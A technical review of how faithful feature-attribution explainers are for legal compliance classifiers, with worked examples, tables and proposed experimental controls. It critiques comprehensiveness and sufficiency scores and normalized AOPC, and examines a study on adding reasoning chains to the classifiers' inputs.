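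| Classifier | Comprehensiveness, correct | Comprehensiveness, incorrect | Sufficiency, correct | Sufficiency, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.694 | 0.323 | 0.048 | −0.093 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.764 | 0.107 | 0.445 | −0.062 |
| RoBERTa (LoRA) | 0.807 | 0.218 | 0.374 | −0.154 |
| Legal-RoBERTa (LoRA) | 0.791 | 0.283 | 0.258 | −0.187 |

Comprehensiveness was much higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones with every classifier, and the other explainers showed the same pattern. With gradient times input, RoBERTa's comprehensiveness on incorrect predictions was negative, at −0.133. The difference between correct and incorrect predictions was statistically significant (p < 0.001) for both measures in all 16 pairings.

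Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that faithfulness is associated with accuracy. They found that pretraining on legal text had no significant effect, and they suggest that such pretraining may improve accuracy without improving explanations.

However, these figures imply that Legal-BERT got only about 16% of its predictions right, which is impossible given its F1 of 0.86 on the task. An overall average lies between the averages of its two groups, and its position between them shows each group's share. With LIME, overall comprehensiveness was 0.210, much closer to the 0.107 for incorrect predictions than to the 0.764 for correct ones. The other three explainers also imply that about 16% were correct.

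The same calculation gives about 25% correct for BERT, 70% for RoBERTa and 77% for Legal-RoBERTa. Perhaps the researchers explained a sample with an unusual number of errors, or grouped the predictions in some other way. The gap between the groups is large and consistent, but it's hard to be sure what the groups are.

The mix of correct and incorrect predictions also strongly affects the overall scores. With LIME, Legal-BERT's overall comprehensiveness was 0.210 and RoBERTa's was 0.629, although the two were close on correct predictions. An explicit model that is right more often could therefore get a higher average even if its attributions hadn't improved.

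These figures can't serve as a baseline for the chain experiment. That experiment used different data and ordinary fine-tuning, while the RoBERTa in the table was fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Is sufficiency a bad test for legal text?

Ikhwantri and Marijan expected sufficiency to be closer to zero for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. This was true in only two of the 16 pairings, BERT with LIME and BERT with Partition SHAP. They argue that sufficiency may not be a reliable indicator in legal compliance checking, because a few salient words can be ambiguous and may not match how legal reasoning works. They suggest that sufficiency would work better on larger units, such as whole sentences or paragraphs.

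Take, for example, an invented clause: "The processor shall not engage another processor without the client's written authorisation." If an explainer's top words are "processor", "engage" and "authorisation", keeping only those words leaves it unclear whether the clause permits or forbids something. A lawyer couldn't judge compliance from those words, and there's little reason to expect a classifier to.

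Evidence from another legal task supports the point about lawyers. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a version of Legal-BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and used two methods, ISR and MaRC, to extract the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert read only the extracts from ten cases. In nine cases for ISR and seven for MaRC, the expert judged that the extracts neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to reach it. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based".

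However, MaRC had the best scores on both automatic measures. On sufficiency, which Namazov and colleagues rescaled so that higher is better, it scored 0.61, against 0.25 for randomly chosen text. Its extracts preserved the classifier's confidence fairly well but were nearly useless to a lawyer.

That makes Ikhwantri and Marijan's argument a weaker reason to ignore sufficiency. Sufficiency is meant to measure whether the words are enough for the classifier, and a classifier may need only fragments that no lawyer would accept. Whether the words make a good legal argument is a question of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep separate from faithfulness.

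Both measures test the classifier on text unlike what it learned from. One gives it three isolated words, and the other gives it the clause with those words deleted, which leaves a broken sentence. This mismatch is a better argument for dismissing the first measure, but it also applies to the second. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the first for this reason and still trust the second, which improved.

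Dropping sufficiency would also make bad explanations harder to spot. In Namazov and colleagues' results, ISR did better than most methods on comprehensiveness, at 0.62 against 0.45 for random text, but its sufficiency of 0.28 was barely above random. The researchers conclude that neither measure should be assessed alone.

Ikhwantri and Marijan argue against sufficiency when discussing the real agreements, before they come to the chains, so their criticism doesn't look like an excuse for the later result. Their suggestion about larger units is also good, and it suits the chain experiment because the input there is already a list of complete statements. A test could remove or keep the log, the argument and the sub-claim as wholes, which would avoid most of the broken grammar and show how much the classifier depends on each step.

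### Were the changes larger than chance?

Ikhwantri and Marijan report significance tests for the difference between correct and incorrect predictions, but none for the difference between explicit and implicit models. They also don't mention repeating the training with different random seeds when they discuss the chain results.

The directions of the changes alone allow a rough calculation. If every pairing were equally likely to go up or down, comprehensiveness would rise in at least seven of 12 about 39% of the time, and in at least 10 about 2% of the time. So the evidence for an improvement looks either unremarkable or fairly strong, depending on how one reads the sentence about BERT. Under the same assumption, sufficiency would improve in no more than two of 12 pairings about 2% of the time, which hints that the chains may have made it worse.

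Even this gives both results too much weight, because the 12 pairings aren't independent. Four of them apply different explainers to the same two Legal-BERT models, one explicit and one implicit, so an unusual training run for either model would affect all four. The 12 pairings amount to only three comparisons between trained models.

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained Legal-BERT on another legal task, predicting which human rights a case involves. They tested how adding a training penalty designed to reduce social stereotypes affects the model's explanations. The penalty pushes apart the model's representations of opposite words related to warmth and competence. They trained each version with five seeds.

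Averaged over five seeds, the penalty lowered F1 by 0.014, and the researchers concluded that it had no reliable effect in either direction. With one of those seeds, it seemed to raise F1 by 0.014, so a study that used only that seed could have reported an improvement that didn't exist.

The penalty affected sufficiency more consistently, making it worse with every seed. When the model was given only the 5% of tokens with the highest SHAP scores, the mean absolute change in its output was 0.128 without the penalty and 0.170 with it. Comprehensiveness hardly changed.

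Sufficiency evidently worsened because of this kind of penalty in general, not because the penalty reduced stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues also trained a control version with the same words paired at random, so that the penalty had nothing to do with stereotypes. Its sufficiency worsened almost as much as with the stereotype penalty, from 0.123 to 0.162.

Ikhwantri and Marijan could add a similar control to the chain experiment by training a third set of classifiers on inputs with the same number of added statements, taken from unrelated arguments. If comprehensiveness rose as much for those classifiers as for the explicit ones, the content of the reasoning could not explain the increase. Without such a control, we can't separate the effect of a useful chain from the effects of longer inputs and a different training set.

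In El Kacemi and colleagues' study, the sufficiency of the ordinary Legal-BERT had a standard deviation of about 0.011 across seeds. This suggests that a slight change, such as the one for RoBERTa with integrated gradients, could easily come from the random choices in training. Their task and their version of the measure are different, though, so 0.011 isn't a threshold for the chain experiment.

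### Would human-written arguments give the same result?

Language models generated all the chains, and Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the chains may contain invented content, inconsistencies and biases. The researchers developed measures of how well each generated case covers its requirement and how consistent its structure is, but acknowledge that these don't guarantee sound logic. Such chains might be unusually easy for a classifier to use, for instance because each statement repeats words from the one before, while human authors may leave larger gaps.

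Ikhwantri and Marijan's later paper, *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), gives some reason for concern. They compared assurance cases written by people with cases generated by GPT-4o, and trained graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, to tell the two kinds apart. The best networks were right for 97% of 72 test cases, whereas always guessing "GPT-4o" would have been right for 85%.

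They also trained networks to predict which statements in an argument are linked, and tested them on human-written cases. On their measure, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. GraphSAGE scored 0.796 after training on human-written cases and 0.636 after training on generated ones. UniGraph, a stronger network, scored 0.855 and 0.667 in the same two conditions.

This matters for the 2025 experiment because a reasoning chain depends on the links between its statements. If generated arguments connect evidence to claims differently from human ones, a classifier trained on generated chains may use human chains less well, and its attributions may also change. But the evidence is indirect. The 2026 study uses a different notation and subject matter, and people wrote only 11 of its test cases. The researchers also had GPT-4o add the links to the generated cases in a separate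 step, which may account for some of the difference.

Training on generated and human-written cases together gave UniGraph its best score, 0.868, although GraphSAGE did slightly worse than with human-written cases alone. A modest set of human-written GDPR arguments could therefore be very useful, even if it were used only for testing. It would show whether comprehensiveness still rises when the chain comes from someone who has had to argue that a company complies.

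## Can scores be compared between a model with a chain and one without?

Raw scores can't safely be compared between the two models, because the lowest and highest scores that any attribution could get depend on the model and the input. Two equally accurate attributions can therefore score differently because they explain different models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that compare models on raw scores, and they warn that those studies' conclusions may be misleading. The compliance study makes the same kind of comparison, since its explicit and implicit classifiers differ in both training and input.

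Deleting words also produces text unlike anything the models were trained on, and a chain can change a model's accuracy and confidence, which affect the scores by themselves.

### Two exact attributions with different scores

In a linear model, there is no doubt about the right attribution, because each input contributes exactly its weight. Edin and colleagues use two such models with four inputs, all equal to 1. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so its reliance is spread out. The other has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so its reliance is concentrated on one input. Both output 1.0. Removing the inputs in order of their true importance lowers the output by these amounts:

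| Inputs removed | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | **0.75** | **0.90** |

Neither attribution contains any error, yet one scores 0.75 and the other 0.90. The concentrated model also does better on sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50), which Edin and colleagues compute by removing the least important inputs first. They accept that it may be good for a model to rely on few features, but they would measure that separately.

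If a chain concentrates the evidence, so that the classifier relies on fewer words, comprehensiveness should rise even if the explainer is no more accurate than before. The higher score would reflect a real change in the classifier, but it wouldn't show that the explanation had become more faithful.

### Chains that repeat the evidence and chains that complete it

Scores also depend on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues show this with two more models:

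OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

A pair counts in the OR model if at least one of its inputs is present, and in the AND model only if both are. With all four inputs present, both models output 1.0.

In the OR model, removing x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ is still there. Removing x₂ as well lowers the output by 0.7, removing x₃ has no further effect, and removing x₄ brings the total drop to 1.0. The average drop over the four steps is 0.6, the highest any order can give. In the AND model, removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 0.7. Removing x₃ next brings the total drop to 1.0, where it stays, so the average drop is 0.925.

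Edin and colleagues searched every possible order to find the highest and lowest values for each model. The highest is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible order for the OR model (0.60).

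Edin and colleagues did not study chains, but chains can plausibly produce both patterns. A chain that repeats evidence from the text acts like the OR model, because either mention may be enough for the prediction. A chain that connects a log of answered requests to the duty to help with a consultation acts more like the AND model, because the prediction may depend on both the log and the chain. Repeating evidence would tend to lower comprehensiveness, and adding a necessary connection would tend to raise it, even if the explainer works no better or worse.

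An AND-like chain would also make sufficiency worse, because a few words alone would no longer support the prediction. This could explain the Legal-BERT results in the compliance study.

### An ignored chain can improve both scores

Suppose we add four inputs with zero weight to the spread-out model. As we remove inputs in order of importance, the total drop in output is now 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, and then 1.0 at each of the last five steps. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.75 to 0.875 and sufficiency improves from 0.50 to 0.25, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

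Edin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with long texts. Models may use only a small part of them, so most removals have no effect and the average moves towards its extreme. Percentage cut-offs don't avoid the problem, because the top 10% of a 50-token input is five tokens, but ten if a chain doubles the length.

Length alone can't explain the compliance results, because it should have improved sufficiency as well. It may still explain part of the rise in comprehensiveness.

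### How normalized AOPC works

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the limits for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

This is the form in their algorithm. The equation in the paper's text instead subtracts the highest possible value in the numerator, which would put every result between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's version, both linear models get the best possible scores, a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, as they should.

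Finding the limits is the hard part. A text of 12 tokens has about 479 million possible orders, and Edin and colleagues tried them all only for texts of up to 12 tokens. For longer texts they use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising orders, B, at each stage:

1. Mask each token on its own and record how far the output falls.
2. Keep the B tokens that cause the largest falls, as the beginnings of B orders.
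3. Extend each order by every token it doesn't yet contain, and keep the B orders with the largest total fall so far.
4. Repeat until the orders include every token. The best one gives the upper limit.

A second search keeps the smallest falls and gives the lower limit. The number of model runs grows with B × N², where N is the number of tokens, so a chain that doubles the input requires about four times as many runs. With B = 5 and a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a 512-token input took about ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Researchers can reuse the limits for every explainer they test on the same model and inputs.

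A narrow search can miss the true limit. In the OR model, for example, removing any single input at the first step has no effect, so a search with B = 1 chooses arbitrarily. If it picks x₃, it next removes x₄ for a fall of 0.3 and ends with an average of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Edin and colleagues therefore double B until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but the news dataset AG News needed 1,000. They suspect, but have not verified, that the cause is groups of words that have an effect only when removed together. Chains that repeat the evidence would create such groups, so a beam size that works for an implicit model may be too small for the explicit one.

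Normalization also doesn't fully remove the effect of interactions. The OR and AND models have the same exact Shapley values, 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄. Removing the inputs in that order gives a raw comprehensiveness of 0.60 for the OR model and 0.85 for the AND model. After normalization the scores are 1.00 and 0.73, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

The AND model falls short of a perfect score because removing x₂ has no effect once x₁ is gone, so the best order removes x₃ next despite its lower Shapley value. Normalized sufficiency has the opposite bias, giving the AND model a perfect score of 0 and the OR model 0.27. A researcher who reported only one of the two measures could therefore still mistake a change in how the model combines evidence for a change in faithfulness.

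### How much normalization changed the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available models, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight explainers. They ranked the models and the explainers by raw scores and again by normalized scores, then used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

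| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On AG News, a correlation of 0.25 means about three in eight pairs of models changed order. Rankings of explainers within a model were much more stable. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalization is unnecessary for comparing explainers on one model but essential for comparing models, even two with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

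The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where normalization didn't change the ranking of models at all. SNLI is a natural language inference dataset, like the compliance data, so the compliance results for sufficiency might also hold after normalization. But the twelve models are spread over five training sets, so some of these rankings are short, and a perfect correlation between short rankings is weak evidence.

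Cheaper corrections exist. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes one by Carton and colleagues, which measures scores against the model's output on an empty input. If S is 1 minus the fall in probability (counting any rise as zero), and S₀ is the value of S for the empty input, then:

normalized sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Suppose a model's probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the rationale and 0.50 for an empty input. S is 0.95 and S₀ is 0.60, so the corrected score is 0.875, where 1 is best. The correction accounts for the part of the 0.90 that never depended on the text, but not for interactions between inputs. The OR and AND models both go from 1.0 with all inputs to 0 with none, so S₀ is 0 for both and the correction does not change their scores.

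*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also divides each score by the score of a random attribution on the same model, so a result above 1 means the attribution did better than random.

### Deleted words and unfamiliar text

There's no reason to expect the unfamiliar text that deletion creates to affect both models equally, and an unequal effect would matter more than an equal one. Deleting ten words from an implicit model's two statements may break both, while deleting ten from an explicit model's longer input may leave several statements intact.

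Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, show how much the model alone can affect a sufficiency score. They fine-tuned four small transformers on six datasets and computed sufficiency for rationales from existing annotations, so every model was tested on the same words. Sufficiency was positive overall for BERT, which suggests that it relied on the surrounding text, but negative overall for ModernBERT, a more recent model. Kamp and colleagues think the two models may react differently to the loss of connecting words. They conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the context around a rationale and gives only relative information.

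How tokens are removed can affect a score as much as which model is tested. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps an attribution's top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other examples, excluding any that would give away the label. It does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The attribution's win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the attribution's tokens do.

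For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The same attribution looked very good by the first method and worse than random by the second. For Qwen 2.5, the two methods agreed almost exactly, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

Text length affected which method gave the higher win rate. Deletion usually did on short texts, but replacement did on long film reviews for most models. With Llama 3.2, the win rate on those reviews was 71.3% for deletion and 91.8% for replacement. A chain makes the input longer, so in a study that uses only deletion, a difference between explicit and implicit models could come from length.

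Comparison with random sets also shows that a high raw score may mean little. Basu and Chakraborty ran 120 tests on the written reasoning of ten large models, removing whole steps instead of single tokens. They counted raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 and a win rate above 55% as good. The two measures disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was good. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%. Removing almost any step damaged its output, so the high raw score didn't show that the explanation had found the important steps.

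*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out two further complications with large generative models: a model may refuse to answer when a prompt looks unnatural, or may answer from knowledge stored in its weights. In the second case, masking the evidence does not change the answer, even if the explanation cites that evidence.

One solution is to train models on incomplete text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An attribution must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. The second condition, which they call validity, rules out most deletion tests on ordinary models.

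Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model called Steerling-8B to restore randomly masked tokens, with the proportion masked varying from none to all. Because its training included masked tokens, the change in its output when a token is masked is easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues note that the same approach works in fine-tuning, though with weaker guarantees.

For the chain experiment, researchers could fine-tune both the explicit and the implicit classifier on partly masked inputs. But a comprehensiveness test hides all the most important words at once, which random masking seldom does. Training on masked text also produces a different classifier from the one people would otherwise use. Basu and Chakraborty make this second objection to F-Fidelity, an evaluation method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. They prefer to test a model as deployed, which seems right for an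 audit. A modified pair of classifiers would be fine for studying whether chains help in general.

### Accuracy and confidence affect the scores

A model that starts with a higher probability can show a larger drop when the important words are removed. In a hypothetical example, an implicit classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.99, an explicit one gives it 0.80, and both drop to 0.50 without those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.49 for the implicit classifier and 0.30 for the explicit one, although both attributions found the right words.

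A chain can also raise average comprehensiveness by making more predictions correct, since comprehensiveness was much higher for correct predictions in the compliance study.

Zhu and colleagues show that training on reasoning can change confidence dramatically. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

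ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of predictions in band m, and N is the total number of predictions. An error of zero means that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average calibration error was 0.506 after training on labels alone and 0.059 after training on rationales and labels. Fine-tuning usually damages calibration, and rationales reduced the damage on 12 of the 18 tasks. Across tasks, the improvement in calibration had a correlation of 0.968 with the change in accuracy. According to a line fitted to these results, calibration improves even when accuracy falls, as long as it falls by less than about six percentage points.

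Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed. Comprehensiveness uses the probability of a class instead, so we can't calculate how much these changes would affect the comprehensiveness score.

Two models with equal accuracy may still differ in confidence. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models and tested the models on eight datasets. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and calibration often shifted while accuracy stayed about the same. They did not normalize their scores, so some of the shifts may come from changes in the range of possible scores.

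Reporting results on more than one scale helps show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency in both probabilities and log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 are both 4 percentage points, but the first is a fall of 1.65 in log-odds and the second a fall of 0.16. Log-odds don't remove the effect of confidence, and can exaggerate it.

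Comparisons with random sets may be less sensitive to confidence. When Basu and Chakraborty varied GPT-2's prompts, its confidence did not predict the win rates. In one case, its average confidence was 88.9%, and the win rate was 95.5% for attention but 24.0% for a gradient-based explainer.

### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

Research on written chains gives reason to be cautious about correcting scores. Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring a chain's unfaithfulness by how often a model gives the same answer with and without it. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have needed the chain.

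Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried this on three families of open models. Some small models seemed very unfaithful, but only because they tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. The researchers therefore divided the score by how often a model without a chain picked the same letter after they shuffled the answer choices.

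The correction removed the bias towards particular letters, but it also tied the score to accuracy. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the raw score (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the corrected one. The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* shuffled the choices differently and reported a stronger correlation, 0.91, which the revised figure of 0.74 replaces.

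Part of this relationship follows from the formula. A model that always answers A scores 1 / 1 = 1. A model that answers every four-choice question correctly also gives the same answer with and without a chain, but shuffling the choices leaves the correct answer under the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so this model scores about 1 / 0.25 = 4. By this measure, the accurate model looks more unfaithful than the one that always answers A.

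Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness. Their result shows why anyone who introduces a correction should check whether the new score simply follows accuracy. It doesn't show that normalized AOPC has the same flaw, since the two corrections work differently.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should choose their measure before seeing the results, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows such disagreement for both measures and for a third, infidelity, which compares the output changes predicted from the attribution scores with the actual changes.

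A chain that repeats evidence can easily cause such a conflict. Suppose one fact contributes 0.7 to the output and appears in both the text and the chain, while another contributes 0.3 and appears once. Keeping only one mention of the repeated fact preserves more of the output than keeping only the weaker fact, so an explanation that cites the repeated fact scores higher on sufficiency. But removing that one mention changes nothing, because the other remains, so an explanation that cites the weaker fact scores higher on comprehensiveness.

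Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness should depend on what the explanation is for. Sufficiency suits an auditor who wants to know which evidence is enough for a decision, and comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know which evidence is necessary for it.

The experiment itself would need several controls:

- **Filler of the same length.** Zhu and colleagues replaced rationales with equally long runs of a meaningless token, and accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone. Training an explicit classifier with such filler is another way, besides adding unrelated statements, to control for length. Each version needs several random seeds.
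- **The same inputs.** The main comparison should use inputs that both classifiers get right, with the others reported separately. These inputs will be easier than average, so the result may not apply to hard cases.
- **The same words.** Researchers could leave the chain in place and rank only the words that both inputs contain. The number of words to remove would then be equal, and the scores would concern the original evidence.
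- **Equal amounts of removed text.** *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a related bias in tests that blank out tokens at random according to their attribution scores. Explainers that give high scores throughout keep more of the text, so the paper's method rescales the scores until each explainer keeps the same proportion.
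- **Two methods of removal, with random baselines.** Each classifier needs its own random rankings, because one may be more fragile than the other.
- **Limits for each classifier and input.** The beam has to be wide enough for the explicit classifier, whose input is longer and may repeat itself.
- **Confidence.** Calibration error and results in log-odds should accompany the main scores.

The evidence for chains would be clearest if the explicit classifier had better normalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the shared words, under both methods of removal, and the classifier trained with filler did not. If only the raw scores improved, the chain might have changed how the classifier uses its input without making the attributions more accurate.

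## Why does the result change with the architecture and the explainer?

In the compliance study, adding a reasoning chain to RoBERTa's input raised comprehensiveness with LIME but not with Partition SHAP, although both explained the same two models. With Legal-BERT, comprehensiveness rose with all four explainers. One source of this pattern is that two sound explainers can give different accounts of the same prediction. Fairer scores might change the pattern, but they wouldn't remove that source.

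### One prediction, four attributions

Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence from two words, but its output can't exceed 1. The stronger word supplies 1 and the weaker word 0.5, so the output is 1. Four common methods divide the credit like this:

| Method | Stronger word | Weaker word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 | 0 |
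| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Gradient times input gives both words a score of zero because the output has levelled off, so a small change in either has no effect. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, scores a word by how much the output drops when only that word is removed. The output falls to 0.5 without the stronger word and stays at 1 without the weaker one. Shapley values also count what each word adds when the other is absent. LIME's scores fall between the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values, depending on how much weight it gives to copies that resemble the original.

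The scores for integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the baseline represents every missing word by a mask symbol with a value of 0.25 instead of zero, the scores become 0.375 and 0.125. The stronger word then gets three times as much credit as the weaker one, instead of twice as much, although the classifier and the text are the same.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explainers each fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, but define "near" differently. Gradient times input uses only very slight reductions of the input. Integrated gradients uses every scaled-down version between zero and the full input, while LIME and Kernel SHAP use copies with words missing.

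They also prove that no linear explanation of a nonlinear classifier can be accurate in every neighbourhood. However well it fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the closest linear model. If the classifier is linear, that gap is zero and a single explanation can be accurate everywhere.

If a chain turns one complex dependence into several simple ones, the explicit model should behave more like a linear model, and the explainers should agree more about it than about the implicit model. Ikhwantri and Marijan did not report a test of this prediction.

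But closer agreement would not prove that the attributions were faithful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a large set of features, few of them active at once. They trained a small classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from 116 of these features in GPT-2 Small, then explained the classifier with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

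The researchers then changed each feature and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. The attributions correlated only weakly with the size of these effects (0.20 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict their direction. Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the attributions explained the small classifier and the interventions acted on GPT-2. Even so, the four explainers' agreement about Legal-BERT is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

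### Explainers that resemble the test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work by hiding words, as do LIME and SHAP. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that leave-one-out gets the best possible result on two simpler tests. One checks whether removing the top-scored word changes the predicted class, and the other checks whether the scores rank words by the effect of removing each one alone. Leave-one-out calculates exactly what these tests measure, so the proof takes only a few lines.

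Comprehensiveness removes several words together, so leave-one-out has no such guarantee. Zhou and Shah instead used a beam search to search for the ranking with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later used a similar method to find the limits of AOPC. On short film reviews, Zhou and Shah's search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP, 0.525 for integrated gradients, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for a random ranking.

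LIME and SHAP came closest to the optimum, as expected of methods that observe the model with many words missing. But integrated gradients slightly beat leave-one-out, so deleting words isn't enough for an explainer to do well on a deletion test.

The clearest evidence of an unfair advantage comes from Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*. They compared leave-one-out with input marginalization, which replaces a word with BERT's likeliest suggestions and averages the results. They then tested both explainers by removing up to 20% of the tokens, highest-scored first, either deleting them or replacing them with BERT's top suggestion. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so lower is better. For natural language inference, the results were:

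| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the words | **0.251** | 0.391 |
| Replace them using BERT | 0.333 | **0.282** |

Each explainer scored best on the test that altered text the same way it did. The same reversal occurred with film reviews. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency also have this bias in principle, although this experiment used neither measure.

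To compare the explainers, they removed each one's top-scored words from film reviews and retrained the classifier on what was left. A larger loss of accuracy means that the explainer had found words that were more useful to the classifier. Leave-one-out did better when they removed 10% of the words, because accuracy fell to 74.6%, compared with 76.2% for input marginalization. There was no significant difference at 20% or 30%. The original claim that input marginalization was better relied on a test that favoured it.

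Input marginalization also gives almost no credit to any word that BERT can guess from the context, even when the classifier depends on it heavily. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word scores near zero. A chain that repeats the evidence would make more of the original words easy to guess, and this alone might lower their scores.

In the compliance study's experiment on real agreements, the deletion-based explainers scored higher than the gradient-based ones. With RoBERTa, average comprehensiveness was 0.629 for LIME and 0.567 for Partition SHAP, compared with 0.450 for integrated gradients and 0.314 for gradient times input. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the lead comes from better explanations and how much from the deletion-based explainers' resemblance to the test.

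The resemblance also doesn't explain why a chain helped with one explainer and not another. It should raise LIME's scores for both the implicit and the explicit model, leaving the difference between them roughly unchanged. And on RoBERTa, LIME and Partition SHAP disagreed even though both work by hiding words.

### Probability, log-odds and saturation

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) is a more recent comparison of deletion-based explainers. It audits small decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option without generating text. The audit covers leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that explains log-odds instead of probabilities, and random scores as a baseline. It doesn't include Partition SHAP or compare attributions with and without a reasoning chain.

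The main comparison used 100 texts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Tev1-0.8B. These are the results for three-way natural language inference and for invented emergency-department notes, which the model sorted by urgency:

| Explainer | Inference: comprehensiveness, probability | Inference: sufficiency | Notes: comprehensiveness, probability | Notes: comprehensiveness, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
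| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.433 | 2.557 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | **0.464** | 2.811 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | **0.260** | 0.453 | **2.868** |
| Log-odds SHAP | **0.664** | 0.287 | 0.446 | 2.811 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.354 |

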